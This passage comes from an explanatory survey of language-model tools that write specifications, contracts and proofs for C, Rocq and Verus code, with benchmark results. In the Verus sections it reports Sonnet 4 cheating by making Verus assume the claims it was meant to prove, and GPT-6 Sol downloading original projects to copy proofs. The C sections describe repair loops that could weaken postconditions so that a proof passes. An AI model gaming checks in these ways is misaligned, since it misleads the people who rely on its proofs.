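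The hard part was defining "equivalent". Strict equality doesn't work, because two copies of the same data type in different files are not equal in Rocq. Mathematicians usually relax equality to isomorphism. Two types A and B are isomorphic if there are functions *to* (from A to B) and *from* (from B to A) that undo each other. A value *a* matches a value *b* if *to*(*a*) = *b*.

Isomorphism works for data but is too loose for theorem statements. In Lean, all proofs of a statement count as the same, so any two true statements are isomorphic. A translator could replace every theorem in the book with 1 = 1 and pass. Theorem therefore requires the parts of a statement to match as well. If a type F(A, B) becomes F′(A′, B′), then A must match A′ and B must match B′. In addition, F and F′ must give matching results for all matching arguments:

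(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′))

Under this definition 2 = 2 is not an acceptable translation of 1 = 1, although both are true, because 1 doesn't match 2.

Models translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements on their own. The remaining 39 included six very difficult statements that blocked the others. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the other 33. Theorem estimates that experts would have needed 2.5 person-years for the proofs, and so claims a speed-up of more than 350 times. The 15 hours do not include the work of building rocq-dove.

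Over 90 per cent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and models never succeeded when they had to translate a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies. Theorem instead gave the models the finished dependencies, so that each attempt added only one statement.

The main attraction of this approach is that people review the generator only once, however many programs it is later used on. The textbook is an easy test of this because it contains no pointers, threads or devices. For systems code, someone would have to decide which differences from the original program are acceptable, such as whether a faster driver may return results in a different order. A program proved equivalent to the original also has every bug the original had.

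VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a commercial project for a customer that had a 1,500-page written specification and an old implementation that leaked memory and crashed. The customer wanted the software to run a hundred times faster. Copying the old program's behaviour exactly would have reproduced the crashes. Theorem's system produced 16,000 lines of code, which the customer deployed without reading them. This is the company's account of its own product, and the customer's decision to deploy the code is weak evidence that the code is correct.

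### Testing a specification with faulty programs

Mutation testing checks whether a specification, whatever its source, rejects programs known to be wrong. The tester makes small faulty changes to a correct program and counts how many of the resulting versions the specification rejects. Three faulty versions of `fill` show how this works.

| Version of fill | Postcondition: buf[0] = v | Postcondition: every byte equals v | Every byte equals v, plus the frame condition |
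|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the first byte | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Writes v + 1 to every byte | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Fills the buffer and also resets a separate counter | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Correct version | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak postcondition catches one faulty version, the full postcondition catches two, and the full contract catches all three. Each faulty version that a specification accepts also shows what that specification is missing. For example, the version that resets a counter is accepted until the contract limits which memory `fill` may change.

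The simplest way to fill in such a table is to run the programs. Suppose n is 3, v is 7 and the buffer starts as 0, 0, 0. The version that writes only the first byte leaves 7, 0, 0, so the full postcondition is false at position 1. The choice of inputs matters, because the same version would pass with n = 1 or with a buffer already full of sevens. To test the frame condition, the tester must save a copy of the surrounding memory before the call, and can detect changes only in the copied memory.

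Using the verifier instead covers all inputs, but a failed proof is harder to interpret. The loop invariant for `fill` mentions every byte, so the version that writes `v + 1` fails the preservation check even if the contract has no postcondition. The tester could wrongly conclude that the contract had detected the fault.

The share of faulty versions that a specification rejects can be used as a score, either for choosing between specifications or for training a model to write them, but it should count only if the correct program passes. Otherwise the postcondition "false" would get a perfect score, because it rejects every version, including the correct one. An empty postcondition accepts everything and scores zero. Preconditions need a separate check. If a contract requires both n ≥ 1 and n < 1, no call satisfies the precondition, so any program can be proved to meet the contract. Checking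 the precondition against a few ordinary calls that it must allow is enough to detect this.

Harmless changes to the code are also useful for testing a specification. A version of `fill` that works from the last byte to the first is correct, so a specification that rejects it constrains a detail that users don't care about.

Mutation testing can miss errors in a specification when the faulty versions are made from the code under test. If the code is wrong and the specification describes it faithfully, the specification will reject every variation and score well despite being wrong. OSVBench avoids this by comparing answers with a reference specification, but a new project doesn't have one, so the tester needs evidence from outside the code, such as worked examples from a manual or from the program's intended users.

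A verifier can also check the specification itself, as Hyperkernel's does by proving that its state machine satisfies a set of declarative properties. This check would catch a state machine that created a process without updating the parent's child count, before anyone looked at the C code. But high-level properties can miss errors too. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses a compression library written in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This property is useful and takes only a few lines to state, but it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. Ruling that out requires a further statement about the file format.

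Fuzzers can test a model's guesses about what code should do. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an approach in which a model adds short invariants to the source as runtime checks, and a fuzzer looks for inputs that break them. Anthropic similarly used an agent to infer properties of more than 100 popular Python packages from their code and documentation, and then test them. The agent found a bug in a NumPy random-number function, although the fix it suggested was wrong. When a check fails, somebody still has to decide whether the program has a bug or the model guessed wrong.

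### Who should write the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run the verification company Proofcraft, have warned against leaving specifications to models. According to a summary of their view in the business magazine Inc. Russia, developers who automate this step may get a false sense of security. The RISC-V interpreter exported from Rocq carried this risk because one model wrote its code, specification and tests. Developers may also check a system less carefully once they see it described as "verified".

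Inc. Russia reports that a tool built by Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. As proofs take less time and money, writing specifications becomes a larger share of the remaining human work, which increases the pressure to automate it too.

Supporters of automation reply that people can concentrate on a short statement at the top and leave everything below it to the checker. Theorem bases its case for rocq-dove on this argument, since people have only one generator to review for a whole class of tasks. The no-crash property for fuzz tests is also short enough for a person to understand and criticise. A model can draft such a statement, but before anyone relies on it, someone who knows the system should read it, and it should be tested against faulty programs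 and independent examples.

How much reading that involves depends on the definitions behind the statement. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. A mathematical theorem might take a few lines, but a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The round-trip theorem for compression is short partly because it only relates two functions. A theorem that the decompressor follows the published file format would need a formal version of that format, and a mistake in the formal version would be as harmful as one in the theorem.

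*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, written by people who have produced a good deal of formal code, argues that such code can be as sloppy as any other. To make the review easier, Succinct had Claude build a document that showed each piece of Lean beside the English statement it was meant to express. The reviewers still had to compare the two, but they found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

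## Generating contracts and loop invariants for C code

Even after people settle what a system must do, an automated verifier needs a contract for every function involved and an invariant for every loop. For C code, people usually write these annotations in ACSL, the language of the `fill` example, and check them with Frama-C's WP component. Most tools that use language models for this job gather facts about the code, prompt the model for annotations, run WP and send its errors back to the model, repeating until WP proves everything or the budget runs out. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) described an early tool of this kind, called AutoSpec.

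### The generate-and-check loop

Tools gather facts first because a model given only the code tends to miss some of the ways the code can fail. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a function that averages the numbers in an array. A model asked for a complete contract required the array's length to be positive, which rules out division by zero, but did not limit the numbers being added. The sum could therefore overflow, and WP left an obligation unproved.

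AutoACSL analyses the program before it prompts the model. It builds a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run and the flow of values between them. From this graph, it extracts the arithmetic on inputs, the condition and updates of each loop, the value returned on each path, and the memory that the function reads and writes. For a recursive function, it also looks for an argument that decreases with each call. AutoACSL turns these facts into instructions in the prompt, such as an instruction to write a precondition that rules out overflow in `sum += a[i]`.

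The model then proposes annotations. A syntax error stops WP before it produces any proof obligations. Otherwise, WP lists which obligations it proved and which it did not, and AutoACSL adds the unproved ones to the next prompt. AutoACSL stops when WP proves everything, when a round makes no progress, or when syntax errors persist for a set number of rounds. If it stops without a full proof, it returns the candidate with the highest share of proved obligations.

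Here is how one round might go for `fill`. Suppose the model writes the annotations shown earlier, except that its first loop invariant is `i < n` instead of `i <= n`. This is an easy mistake to make, since the loop runs while i < n. WP should then give these results:

| Proof obligation | Result |
|---|---|
| i < n on entry to the loop | Proved, because n ≥ 1 |
| i < n still holds after each pass | Not proved |
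| Every byte before i equals v, on entry and after each pass | Proved |
| The postcondition | Proved |

The tool returns the second line to the model as an error. The model changes the invariant to `i <= n`, which also holds after the last pass, and WP proves all the obligations.

The first set of results was less promising than it looked. When the loop ends, WP assumes both that the invariant i < n holds and that the loop condition i < n is false. These assumptions contradict each other, so any postcondition follows from them, including one that requires every byte to be 99. One false invariant can therefore produce a high share of proved obligations, so that share is a poor way to choose between unfinished candidates.

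After the correction, the proof no longer needs the precondition n ≥ 1, but no error message prompts the model to remove it.

The right fix also depends on the kind of error. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) separates errors that make a specification logically wrong or insufficient from "practical" ones, where the specification is logically right but the verifier needs more guidance to check it. In one practical error, the model had left out a command that tells VeriFast to unfold a definition, and adding the command is enough to fix it. If the model changes the contract's meaning instead, the verifier may accept a worse contract.

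### AutoACSL on small programs

Zhou, Luo and Xu tested AutoACSL on 604 programs from four collections. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such collections usually contain programs of fewer than 50 lines. The AutoACSL evaluation measured the percentage of programs whose annotations had no syntax errors and the percentage for which WP then proved every obligation. The second percentage counts only programs that passed the first test, so the last column below multiplies the two.

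| Model | No syntax errors | Full proof, among those | Full proof, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-o4 Mini | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| Grok-4.1 | 74% | 91% | 67% |

Zhou and colleagues also gave each model the code without the extracted facts. Adding the facts raised the full-proof rate by 24.7 per cent for Gemini-3 and 51.7 per cent for Grok-4.1, with the two OpenAI models in between. These appear to be relative gains, which would put the code-only rates at about 77 and 60 per cent. Grok-4.1 also had the largest relative gain in syntactic correctness, at 64.4 per cent, while Gemini-3 rose from 90 to 98 per cent on that measure.

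The facts helped most with difficult code. Gemini-3's full-proof rate rose from 44 to 77 per cent on programs that combined several loops with pointers or several arrays, compared with a rise from 91 to 99 per cent on programs with no arrays or pointers and at most one loop. Systems code has many functions of the harder kind, so the 77 per cent figure is a better guide to performance on systems code than the overall figure.

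The study didn't measure how strong the contracts were. It reports the average number of proof obligations (16 for Gemini-3) and treats a higher number as a possible sign of a more comprehensive specification. This number is a weak indicator, since stating the same postcondition twice also adds an obligation.

### Preguss and the absence of runtime errors

Larger programs are harder to annotate because the annotations depend on one another. A function's postcondition has to be strong enough for its callers, and each caller has to satisfy the function's precondition. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, reduce the problem by aiming only to prove the absence of runtime errors, such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. Their tool, Preguss, uses a static analyser to find where such errors might occur and then works on these places one at a time.

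In one example, a function `abs` returns −x when x is negative. This overflows for the smallest integer, INT_MIN, because its positive counterpart is too large for the type. The analyser adds an assertion before the return statement, requiring x to be greater than INT_MIN. The model turns this assertion into a precondition of `abs`, and WP checks the precondition wherever the program calls the function. The check passes for `abs(-42)` and fails for `abs(INT_MIN)`, so the failure appears at the call that causes the bug.

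A model that sees only the code often writes a postcondition instead, that the result is x or −x depending on the sign of x. WP cannot prove this because of the one bad input, and the failed proof does not show the developer which call is faulty.

Wang and colleagues count a program as verified when WP proves that it has no runtime errors. On real programs of more than a thousand lines, Preguss reduced the number of annotations that needed human intervention by 80.6 to 88.9 per cent. It also helped find six confirmed runtime errors in a spacecraft control system with 1,280 lines and 48 functions. Runtime errors are bugs under the rules of C regardless of what the software is meant to do, so proving their absence does not require a strong contract.

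### SpecSyn and the strength of contracts

SpecSyn is designed to capture more of what a function does. It splits a program into segments and starts with the functions that call no others, so that their contracts are ready when it reaches their callers. It keeps mutually recursive functions together in one segment. For each function or loop, the model generates annotations, and SpecSyn keeps those that WP accepts and sends the others back for repair.

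SpecSyn then applies mutation testing to the accepted annotations. It makes faulty variants of the code, discards any that compile to the same binary as the original, and runs WP on the rest. If the annotations reject fewer than 75 per cent of the variants, SpecSyn shows the model one that they failed to reject and asks for an annotation that would exclude it. Without this step, SpecSyn recovered 63 per cent of the reference annotations, down from 76 per cent.

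That share, called recall, comes from a benchmark of 50 C files from 14 code repositories. The files average 456 lines, and seven have more than 1,000. People wrote a set of reference annotations for each file. A reference annotation counts as covered if WP can prove it equivalent to what the tool generated at the same point. A second measure, precision, is the share of generated annotations that WP accepts when they are added to the reference version.

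*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer tool on the same benchmark. This tool can revise contracts it has already finished. Suppose one function has a correct but weak postcondition, and a second function calls it. WP accepts the first contract and then fails on the second. SpecSyn keeps trying to repair the second contract, whereas SpecAgent can strengthen the first.

| Tool | Model | Precision | Recall |
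|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAgent | DeepSeek-V4 | 97% | 89% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 | 96% | 82% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4 | 92% | 82% |
| SpecSyn | GPT-5 | 97% | 76% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 88% | 68% |
| SpecSyn | DeepSeek-V4 | 84% | 62% |
| Preguss | GPT-5 | 94% | 31% |
| AutoSpec | GPT-5 | 67% | 16% |

Preguss has high precision but low recall because its narrower goal allows it to leave out most of what a function does. Checking only whether WP accepted the annotations would show little difference between Preguss and SpecSyn.

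Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, could edit files and run Frama-C in this comparison. With DeepSeek-V4, it did much better than SpecSyn did with the same model, so a capable agent may gain little from SpecSyn's fixed sequence of steps. SpecAgent beat Codex by a smaller margin, about seven percentage points of recall. Most of SpecAgent's improvement came in the first six to eight calls to its agents, by which point only 60 to 64 per cent of runs had passed all of WP's checks.

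SpecAgent also tests a contract's strength without using faulty variants. It calls a function twice with the same arguments and uses WP to try to prove, from the contract alone, that the two results are equal. The greatest-common-divisor contract that Kani proved would fail this test, because it guarantees only a positive result and so allows the first call to return 1 and the second to return 2. The test checks only return values, so it could not assess the contract for `fill`, which returns none. A wrong contract can also pass, such as one under which the greatest common divisor is always 1.

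A more practical measure is whether the annotations help to prove properties that somebody else has chosen. SpecSyn's annotations were enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 such properties, compared with 883 for Codex, which used the older GPT-5 in these tests, and 510 for Preguss. For three of the programs, people had derived the properties from documentation and test suites, and SpecSyn's annotations were enough to prove 560 of those 608. This is good evidence that its contracts contain useful information. Preguss did slightly better on 544 properties about runtime errors, with 337 proved to SpecSyn's 324.

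SpecSyn took about two hours, 148 model queries and 350 verifier runs per file. Ma and colleagues compare this with the five months people spent verifying one of the programs, a parser for security certificates. SpecSyn proved 120 of the parser's 142 properties, so it did not replace all of that work.

### The frame problem

A contract's memory requirements can also be too weak. The frame problem is that reasoning about a call requires knowing what the function leaves unchanged, but listing everything would be impractical. The `assigns` clause addresses part of this problem, but C lets two pointers refer to the same memory, so the contract may also have to require that certain regions do not overlap.

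Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, illustrate this with a function that adds the first two numbers in a buffer and stores the sum at the address `eaten`. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

```c
int parse_value(const uint16_t *buf, uint16_t len,
                uint16_t *eaten) {
  if (buf == NULL || eaten == NULL || len < 2)
    return -1;
  *eaten = buf[0];
  *eaten += buf[1];
  return 0;
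}
```

Preguss generated a contract that requires `buf` to be readable and `eaten` to be writable, and allows the function to change only `*eaten`. WP proved this contract in full. Suppose the buffer holds 3 and 5, and a caller passes the address of its second element as `eaten`. The call meets the precondition, but the result is 6 instead of the expected 8, because the first assignment overwrites the 5 with 3 and the next line adds 3 and 3.

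The proof is valid because the contract does not require the sum to be correct. If the postcondition had required `*eaten` to equal the sum of the two original numbers, WP could not have proved it without a condition ruling out the overlap. Weak postconditions therefore make missing memory conditions harder to notice.

AutoFraming derives the memory conditions by program analysis and does not leave them to the model. For each pointer parameter, it works out which region the function may access. It then looks for pairs of pointers that could refer to the same kind of data, where one is used for writing and the other affects a written value. For each such pair it adds a precondition that the regions are separate. It also traces which inputs can influence each written location, including inputs that only decide whether the write happens. For `parse_value` this gives:

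```c
requires \separated(buf + (0 .. len-1), eaten);
assigns  *eaten \from buf[0 .. len-1], len;
```

The model writes the rest of the contract around these lines. It may strengthen them but may not delete or weaken them. AutoFraming accepts a revision only if WP proves at least one more obligation and still proves all those it had proved before.

The generated precondition is slightly too strict. It forbids a caller from storing the result in the third element of a three-element buffer, which would be safe because the function never reads that element. This is much less harmful than allowing a wrong sum, but it may cause a caller's own proof to fail.

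Zhou and colleagues tested AutoFraming on 84 functions from nine real programs, including parts of two embedded operating systems. They left out functions whose contracts need specially defined recursive predicates. A function passed if its `assigns` clause was present and complete, WP proved every obligation about what the function changes, and a separate analyser found no missing dependencies. With AutoFraming, 78 functions passed using Gemini-2.5-Pro and 77 using GPT-5.2, compared with 28 for Preguss. Of 51 small textbook programs, 49 passed using Gemini-2.5-Pro and 48 using GPT-5.2, compared with 41 for Preguss and 23 for AutoSpec.

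WP proved 94 per cent of the obligations in Preguss's contracts for the 84 functions, but only a third of the functions passed. After Zhou and colleagues used AutoFraming to improve those contracts, 80 functions passed. The number of obligations rose from 1,378 to 1,687, and WP proved 96.8 per cent of them.

The fixed memory conditions account for much of the gain. When the model received the results of the analysis but had to write the conditions itself, only 54 functions passed, about as many as with verifier feedback alone. But none of the three checks directly tests whether a contract is missing a condition like the one `parse_value` needs. Most of Preguss's failures were warnings about absent or incomplete `assigns` clauses, so the improvement on overlapping memory is less certain.

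### What a high proof rate shows

WP's proof shows that the code satisfies the contract. In all these tools the model derives the contract from the code, so it can copy a bug into the contract, the same risk as with OSVBench's kernel specifications. Suppose the loop in `fill` ran while i < n − 1 and never set the last byte. A postcondition that matched this code would cover every byte except the last, WP would prove it, and the function would count toward the tool's success rate.

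Stronger contracts don't solve this, because the strongest contract for a faulty function describes the fault exactly. *Fun2spec Code Contract Synthesis At Scale* (2026) presents a tool for industrial C++ code that can generate the strongest possible contract 60 per cent of the time. SpecSyn's recall has the same limitation, since people drafted most of its reference annotations from the implementation.

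A model may still infer what the code was supposed to do. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Specification Synthesis by Symbolic Methods*, generated annotations for buggy programs and concluded that their method captured the program's intended behaviour rather than its actual behaviour. For the faulty `fill`, such a model would write a specification requiring every byte to equal v, and WP would fail to prove it, which would alert the developer to the problem.

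The generate-and-check loop can hide the bug again. SpecAgent, for example, can edit only the annotations, not the code. If such a tool treats the failed proof as a mistake in the contract, the easiest repair is to drop the last byte from the postcondition, after which WP reports a full proof. The first draft would then have been more useful than the final contract, so it is worth keeping the drafts and having someone check every postcondition the loop weakened.

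## Generating proofs for Rust systems code with Verus

In most research on the Rust verifier Verus, the model receives code and a specification and must leave both unchanged, so that it can't weaken the specification when its proof fails. The model may only add the proof annotations that Verus needs to verify the code against the specification, and a separate checker rejects the answer if anything else has changed.

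The added text is mainly loop invariants, assertions and lemmas. An assertion states a fact at one point in the code, which Verus proves and then uses in the rest of the proof. A lemma is a function with a contract but no executable code. A proof that calls a lemma must establish its precondition and can then rely on its postcondition.

*VeruSAGE* gives an example from NRKernel, a verified page table (the structure that maps a program's memory addresses to physical ones). With the names shortened, the function is:

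```rust
fn max_address(w: u64) -> (ret: u64)
    requires 32 <= w <= 52,
    ensures  ret < 0x10_0000_0000_0000,
{
    (1u64 << w) - 1
}
```

The number in the postcondition is 2^52. Shifting 1 left by w places gives 2^w, so the function returns 2^w − 1, which is at most 2^52 − 1. The code is correct, but Verus cannot prove by itself that the subtraction stays above zero or that the result is below 2^52. It normally treats machine integers as ordinary numbers, and in that mode its solver knows too little about shifts. Two assertions before the last line fix this:

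```rust
    assert(1u64 << w > 1) by(bit_vector)
        requires 32 <= w <= 52;
    assert(1u64 << w <= 0x10_0000_0000_0000) by(bit_vector)
        requires 32 <= w <= 52;
```

`by(bit_vector)` makes the solver reason about individual bits. In this mode, the solver can't use the function's precondition automatically, so each assertion repeats it. The first assertion shows that the subtraction is safe. The second shows that 2^w is at most 2^52, so 2^w − 1 is less than 2^52.

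### Permission tokens for raw pointers

Rust's borrow checker does not protect data reached through raw pointers, which a program can copy freely. Verus therefore separates the pointer from the right to use it and represents that right as a permission token. The token exists only during verification, not in the compiled program.

A token records an address and what is stored there. Code needs the matching token to read through a pointer, and exclusive access to that token to write. Freeing the memory uses the token up. Rust's ownership rules prevent the code from duplicating a token, so two tokens never cover the same memory. This is the idea behind separation logic, expressed through Rust's type system. If the C function `parse_value` had to receive separate tokens for its buffer and its result, no caller could make the two overlap.

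The difficulty for a model is keeping track of the tokens. For a linked list, the proof might keep a collection with one token per node and an invariant that matches each token to its node. Each operation takes out the token it needs, uses it, and puts back an updated one without breaking the invariant.

There is little evidence on how well models do this. *VeruSAGE* left out functions that use permissions for unsafe data types or Verus's special notation for state machines, on the advice of Verus experts, who consider these features very complex and rarely used. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle raw pointers, even though two of the systems tested, a memory allocator and a library for replicating data structures, use them.

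### From AutoVerus to tasks cut from real systems

AutoVerus, an early system for writing Verus proofs, worked on small programs such as binary search. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, notes on a talk by AutoVerus researcher Shan Lu, lists its three phases. The model drafts several proofs, specialised agents refine them, and other agents repair the remaining errors. Each repair agent handles one kind of error, such as a failed postcondition, and AutoVerus keeps whichever draft has the fewest errors. With GPT-4o, it proved 90 per cent of the programs in a benchmark of 150.

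The same approach did badly on systems code. RagVerus, which added example proofs from the same project to the prompt, still proved no more than about 20 per cent of the tasks in three verified systems. It was unclear whether the model or the agent design caused the poor results, so *VeruSAGE* tested several of each.

The researchers took eight verified Rust systems and turned each function that needed a proof into a separate task. They used Verus's logs to find everything the proof depended on and copied it into one file. The file kept the contracts of other functions and lemmas that the proof used but omitted their bodies, so the model could call them but not copy their proofs. The researchers then deleted the target function's proof and discarded the function if Verus could verify it without one.

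This produced 849 tasks, which are larger than textbook exercises and have fewer loops. The average file has 947 lines, about half of them specification, and the original proof takes 50 lines. Tasks average 0.08 loops each, compared with 1.6 in the AutoVerus benchmark, so finding loop invariants matters much less. The loops that do occur can still be demanding, such as one in the operating system Atmosphere that has 149 lines of invariants.

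The table shows the share of tasks each model solved with whichever of two agent designs worked better for that model overall. It lists Anvil, which verifies software for managing clusters of servers, as two systems.

| System | Tasks | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, logic library | 104 | 48% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Anvil, controller | 63 | 19% | 32% | 24% | 37% |
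| IronKV, key-value store | 118 | 35% | 44% | 69% | 84% |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 62% | 72% | 75% | 90% |
| Node Replication | 29 | 72% | 83% | 86% | 100% |
| NRKernel, page table | 204 | 30% | 48% | 55% | 74% |
| Atmosphere, operating system | 157 | 37% | 45% | 62% | 83% |
| Storage system | 63 | 49% | 62% | 70% | 78% |
| Vest, parser | 22 | 68% | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| All | 849 | 41% | 55% | 64% | 81% |

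Memorisation is unlikely to explain the best results. Sonnet 4.5 solved 83 per cent of the Atmosphere tasks, even though Atmosphere's code was not online until after all four models had been released.

Putting everything relevant in one file makes the work easier. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the whole Atmosphere project for two tasks that it had already solved as single files. It solved one. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost more than $40 before hitting a usage limit.

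### Why more guidance helped the weaker models

One of the two designs, called hands-off, was an ordinary coding agent with a short prompt. The agent could run Verus, search Verus's standard library, and run a program that detects forbidden changes. It decided for itself what to try and when to give up.

The hands-on design extended AutoVerus. After each Verus run, a planning agent chose a specialist in an area such as induction or arithmetic, which proposed a small edit. Fixed rules determined whether the edit was kept. The process ended when the proof succeeded, or after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

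| Model | Hands-off: solved | Hands-off: cost per task | Hands-on: solved | Hands-on: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.81 | 41% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 55% | $0.52 |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.65 | 58% | $1.72 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.61 | 67% | $1.47 |

The guidance more than doubled o4-mini's success rate but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 14 percentage points, partly because it supplied abilities the weaker models lacked. Without it, o4-mini left syntax errors in 38 per cent of its final answers and GPT-5 in 16 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the Sonnet models. The weaker models also stopped too early. On the Anvil controller, o4-mini ran Verus fewer than three times per task, and the hands-on design made it continue.

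Sonnet 4.5 had neither problem, so the small steps mostly restricted it. On one task from the memory allocator, it needed ten guided steps and found the proof only after the 20-minute limit. Without the guided steps, it added 53 lines in its first attempt and finished within three attempts and two and a half minutes. The fixed rules also sometimes rejected a draft that would have led to a proof.

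The pattern across the four models is clear, but its cause is less certain because the designs differ in several ways. For instance, the hands-off agent had no fixed time limit and spent almost four times as much on Sonnet 4.5. Guidance did not always help GPT-5 either, as its success rate on IronKV fell from 62 to 44 per cent.

Strong models given freedom still benefit from tools. Access to the standard library and the cheating checker let GPT-5 prove 26 per cent more tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 nine per cent more. Without the checker, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14 per cent of tasks, for example by telling Verus to assume the claim it was meant to prove.

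### Where the proofs failed

The Anvil controller was the hardest system for every model. Many of the proofs Sonnet 4.5 failed to find there need an inductive invariant, a property that every step of the system preserves. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and each step adds 2. It never equals 5, but "the counter is not 5" is not inductive, because a step from 3 would break it. The proof has to use the stronger property that the counter is even. In a distributed system with many messages in transit, the stronger property can be much harder to find, and the error messages don't show it.

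NRKernel's developers hid some definitions from other parts of the project and provided lemmas about them instead. Sonnet 4.5 often responded that the proof was impossible without seeing the definitions, although the lemmas were enough. In the storage system, a macro generates some of the functions that the proof depends on, and the model failed to work out what the macro would produce.

Successful proofs can still be needlessly long. Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines where people had added 9. In one 17-line proof from Atmosphere, Verus needed only one line, a call to a library lemma. A program can shorten such proofs by deleting lines and running Verus again.

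### What a fixed specification leaves to people

All 849 tasks come from finished proofs, so every contract is known to be provable. People had already divided each system into functions and lemmas of manageable size. *VeruSAGE* reports no evidence that models can make this division well, and wal.sh likewise limits the claim to proofs of fixed, human-written specifications.

Unfinished work gives some idea of what happens without those guarantees. Atmosphere's developers had 10 unproved lemmas in one file. Sonnet 4.5 completed the file in 12 minutes for $11, after reporting that the statements of five lemmas needed changes. The developers agreed with all five. Under one lemma, removing the first element of any non-empty sequence would leave a sequence that does not contain that element, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. After several failed proofs, the model found this counterexample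 and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

Here the freedom to question the specification was valuable, but it worked because the model reported its changes and the developers reviewed them.

The researchers also tested 25 functions with missing or incomplete proofs, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 23. People had already written part of the proof for 17 of the functions. The model completed 16 of these with the partial proof but only 6 without it, so much of its success depended on what people had written.

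### Taking away the lemmas

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) cites another study as reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9 per cent of VeruSAGE-Bench at $13.65 per task. The best evidence on newer models comes from the harder tasks that Silva, Afonso and colleagues built from six verified projects, five of which are also in VeruSAGE-Bench. They varied how much of the original proof the model received.

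Each target has a series of levels. At level 1, only one lemma lacks a proof. Higher levels omit more proofs and then whole lemmas, including their statements. At the last level, the model gets the target and its contract but none of the supporting lemmas. For example, a function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no value more than twice has 17 supporting lemmas and 24 levels. One of these lemmas is that the number of times a value occurs in two joined sequences is the sum of its counts in each.

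With a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets, but Silva and colleagues estimate that it can reliably solve only 35 per cent of the levels. The second figure is lower because a few theorems have very many levels. One theorem about Anvil accounts for 894 of the 2,784 levels in the sample, and Sol stopped being reliable on it after level 23. All eight targets that Sol failed to finish have at least 86 levels.

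The 35 per cent score is therefore a poor estimate of success on a typical function. It does show a weakness, since the longest series usually belong to a project's main correctness theorems. The spending limit explains some of Sol's failures, but perhaps not most of them. GPT-6 Luna also scored 35 per cent, at about a fifth of the cost, and it never reached the limit in the tests on each project's longest series.

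Sol rarely reproduced the human-written proofs. In 200 tasks with deleted lemmas, it completed 32 per cent without writing any new lemmas and 53 per cent with entirely different ones. This suggests that it was not reproducing memorised proofs. In a preliminary run with internet access, however, Sol downloaded the original projects and copied their proofs in 11 attempts. The researchers discarded that run and removed network access.

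### Repair from counterexamples

When a proof fails, Verus often reports only which claim it could not prove. It cannot easily provide a counterexample, which would be more useful, because it translates the program into a long formula in which the original variables are hard to recognise. For one small function that finds the largest number in a list, the formula had 7,083 lines, and the solver returned "unknown".

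Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, have a language model write a much smaller query instead. The query uses the program's own variables, covers only the failed claim, and may make simplifying assumptions such as a list of length two. A solver then looks for values that break the claim. One of their examples adds the numbers from 1 to n, and its main loop shows how the values help:

```rust
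while i < n
    invariant sum == i * (i + 1) / 2
{
    i = i + 1;
    sum = sum + i;
}
```

Both variables start at 0, and after the loop `sum` must equal n(n + 1)/2. With only this invariant, the proof fails. For example, the values n = 3, i = 5 and sum = 15 satisfy the invariant and end the loop, but the correct answer is 6. The program can never reach this state because `i` stops at n, but the invariant, though true, is too weak to rule it out. Adding `i <= n` excludes the state and completes the proof.

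If the model instead makes the mistake from the `fill` example and adds `i < n`, one counterexample is n = 3, i = 2 and sum = 3. The program reaches this state, so the model has to replace the invariant. ExVerus asks a model to decide which of these two situations applies, generates several repairs, and prefers those that exclude the most counterexamples. For loop invariants, it also inserts the counterexample's values into a copy of the loop and runs Verus to confirm that they cause the failure. It does not check counterexamples to other claims.

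On the AutoVerus benchmark, ExVerus with Sonnet 4.5 solved 88 per cent of tasks, compared with 75 per cent for AutoVerus, which was at a disadvantage because it had been built for an older version of Verus. A basic loop that showed the model its errors and asked it to try again solved 84 per cent, nearly as many as ExVerus. ExVerus had a larger lead over the loop on a harder set of 68 programs, solving 41 per cent to the loop's 29 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ExVerus cost $0.04 per task, about a quarter as much as AutoVerus.

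These programs are all small, and much of the method is designed for loop invariants. The method may help less with systems code, where loops are rare and the missing proof step is more often a lemma or an inductive invariant.

### Training a cheaper model

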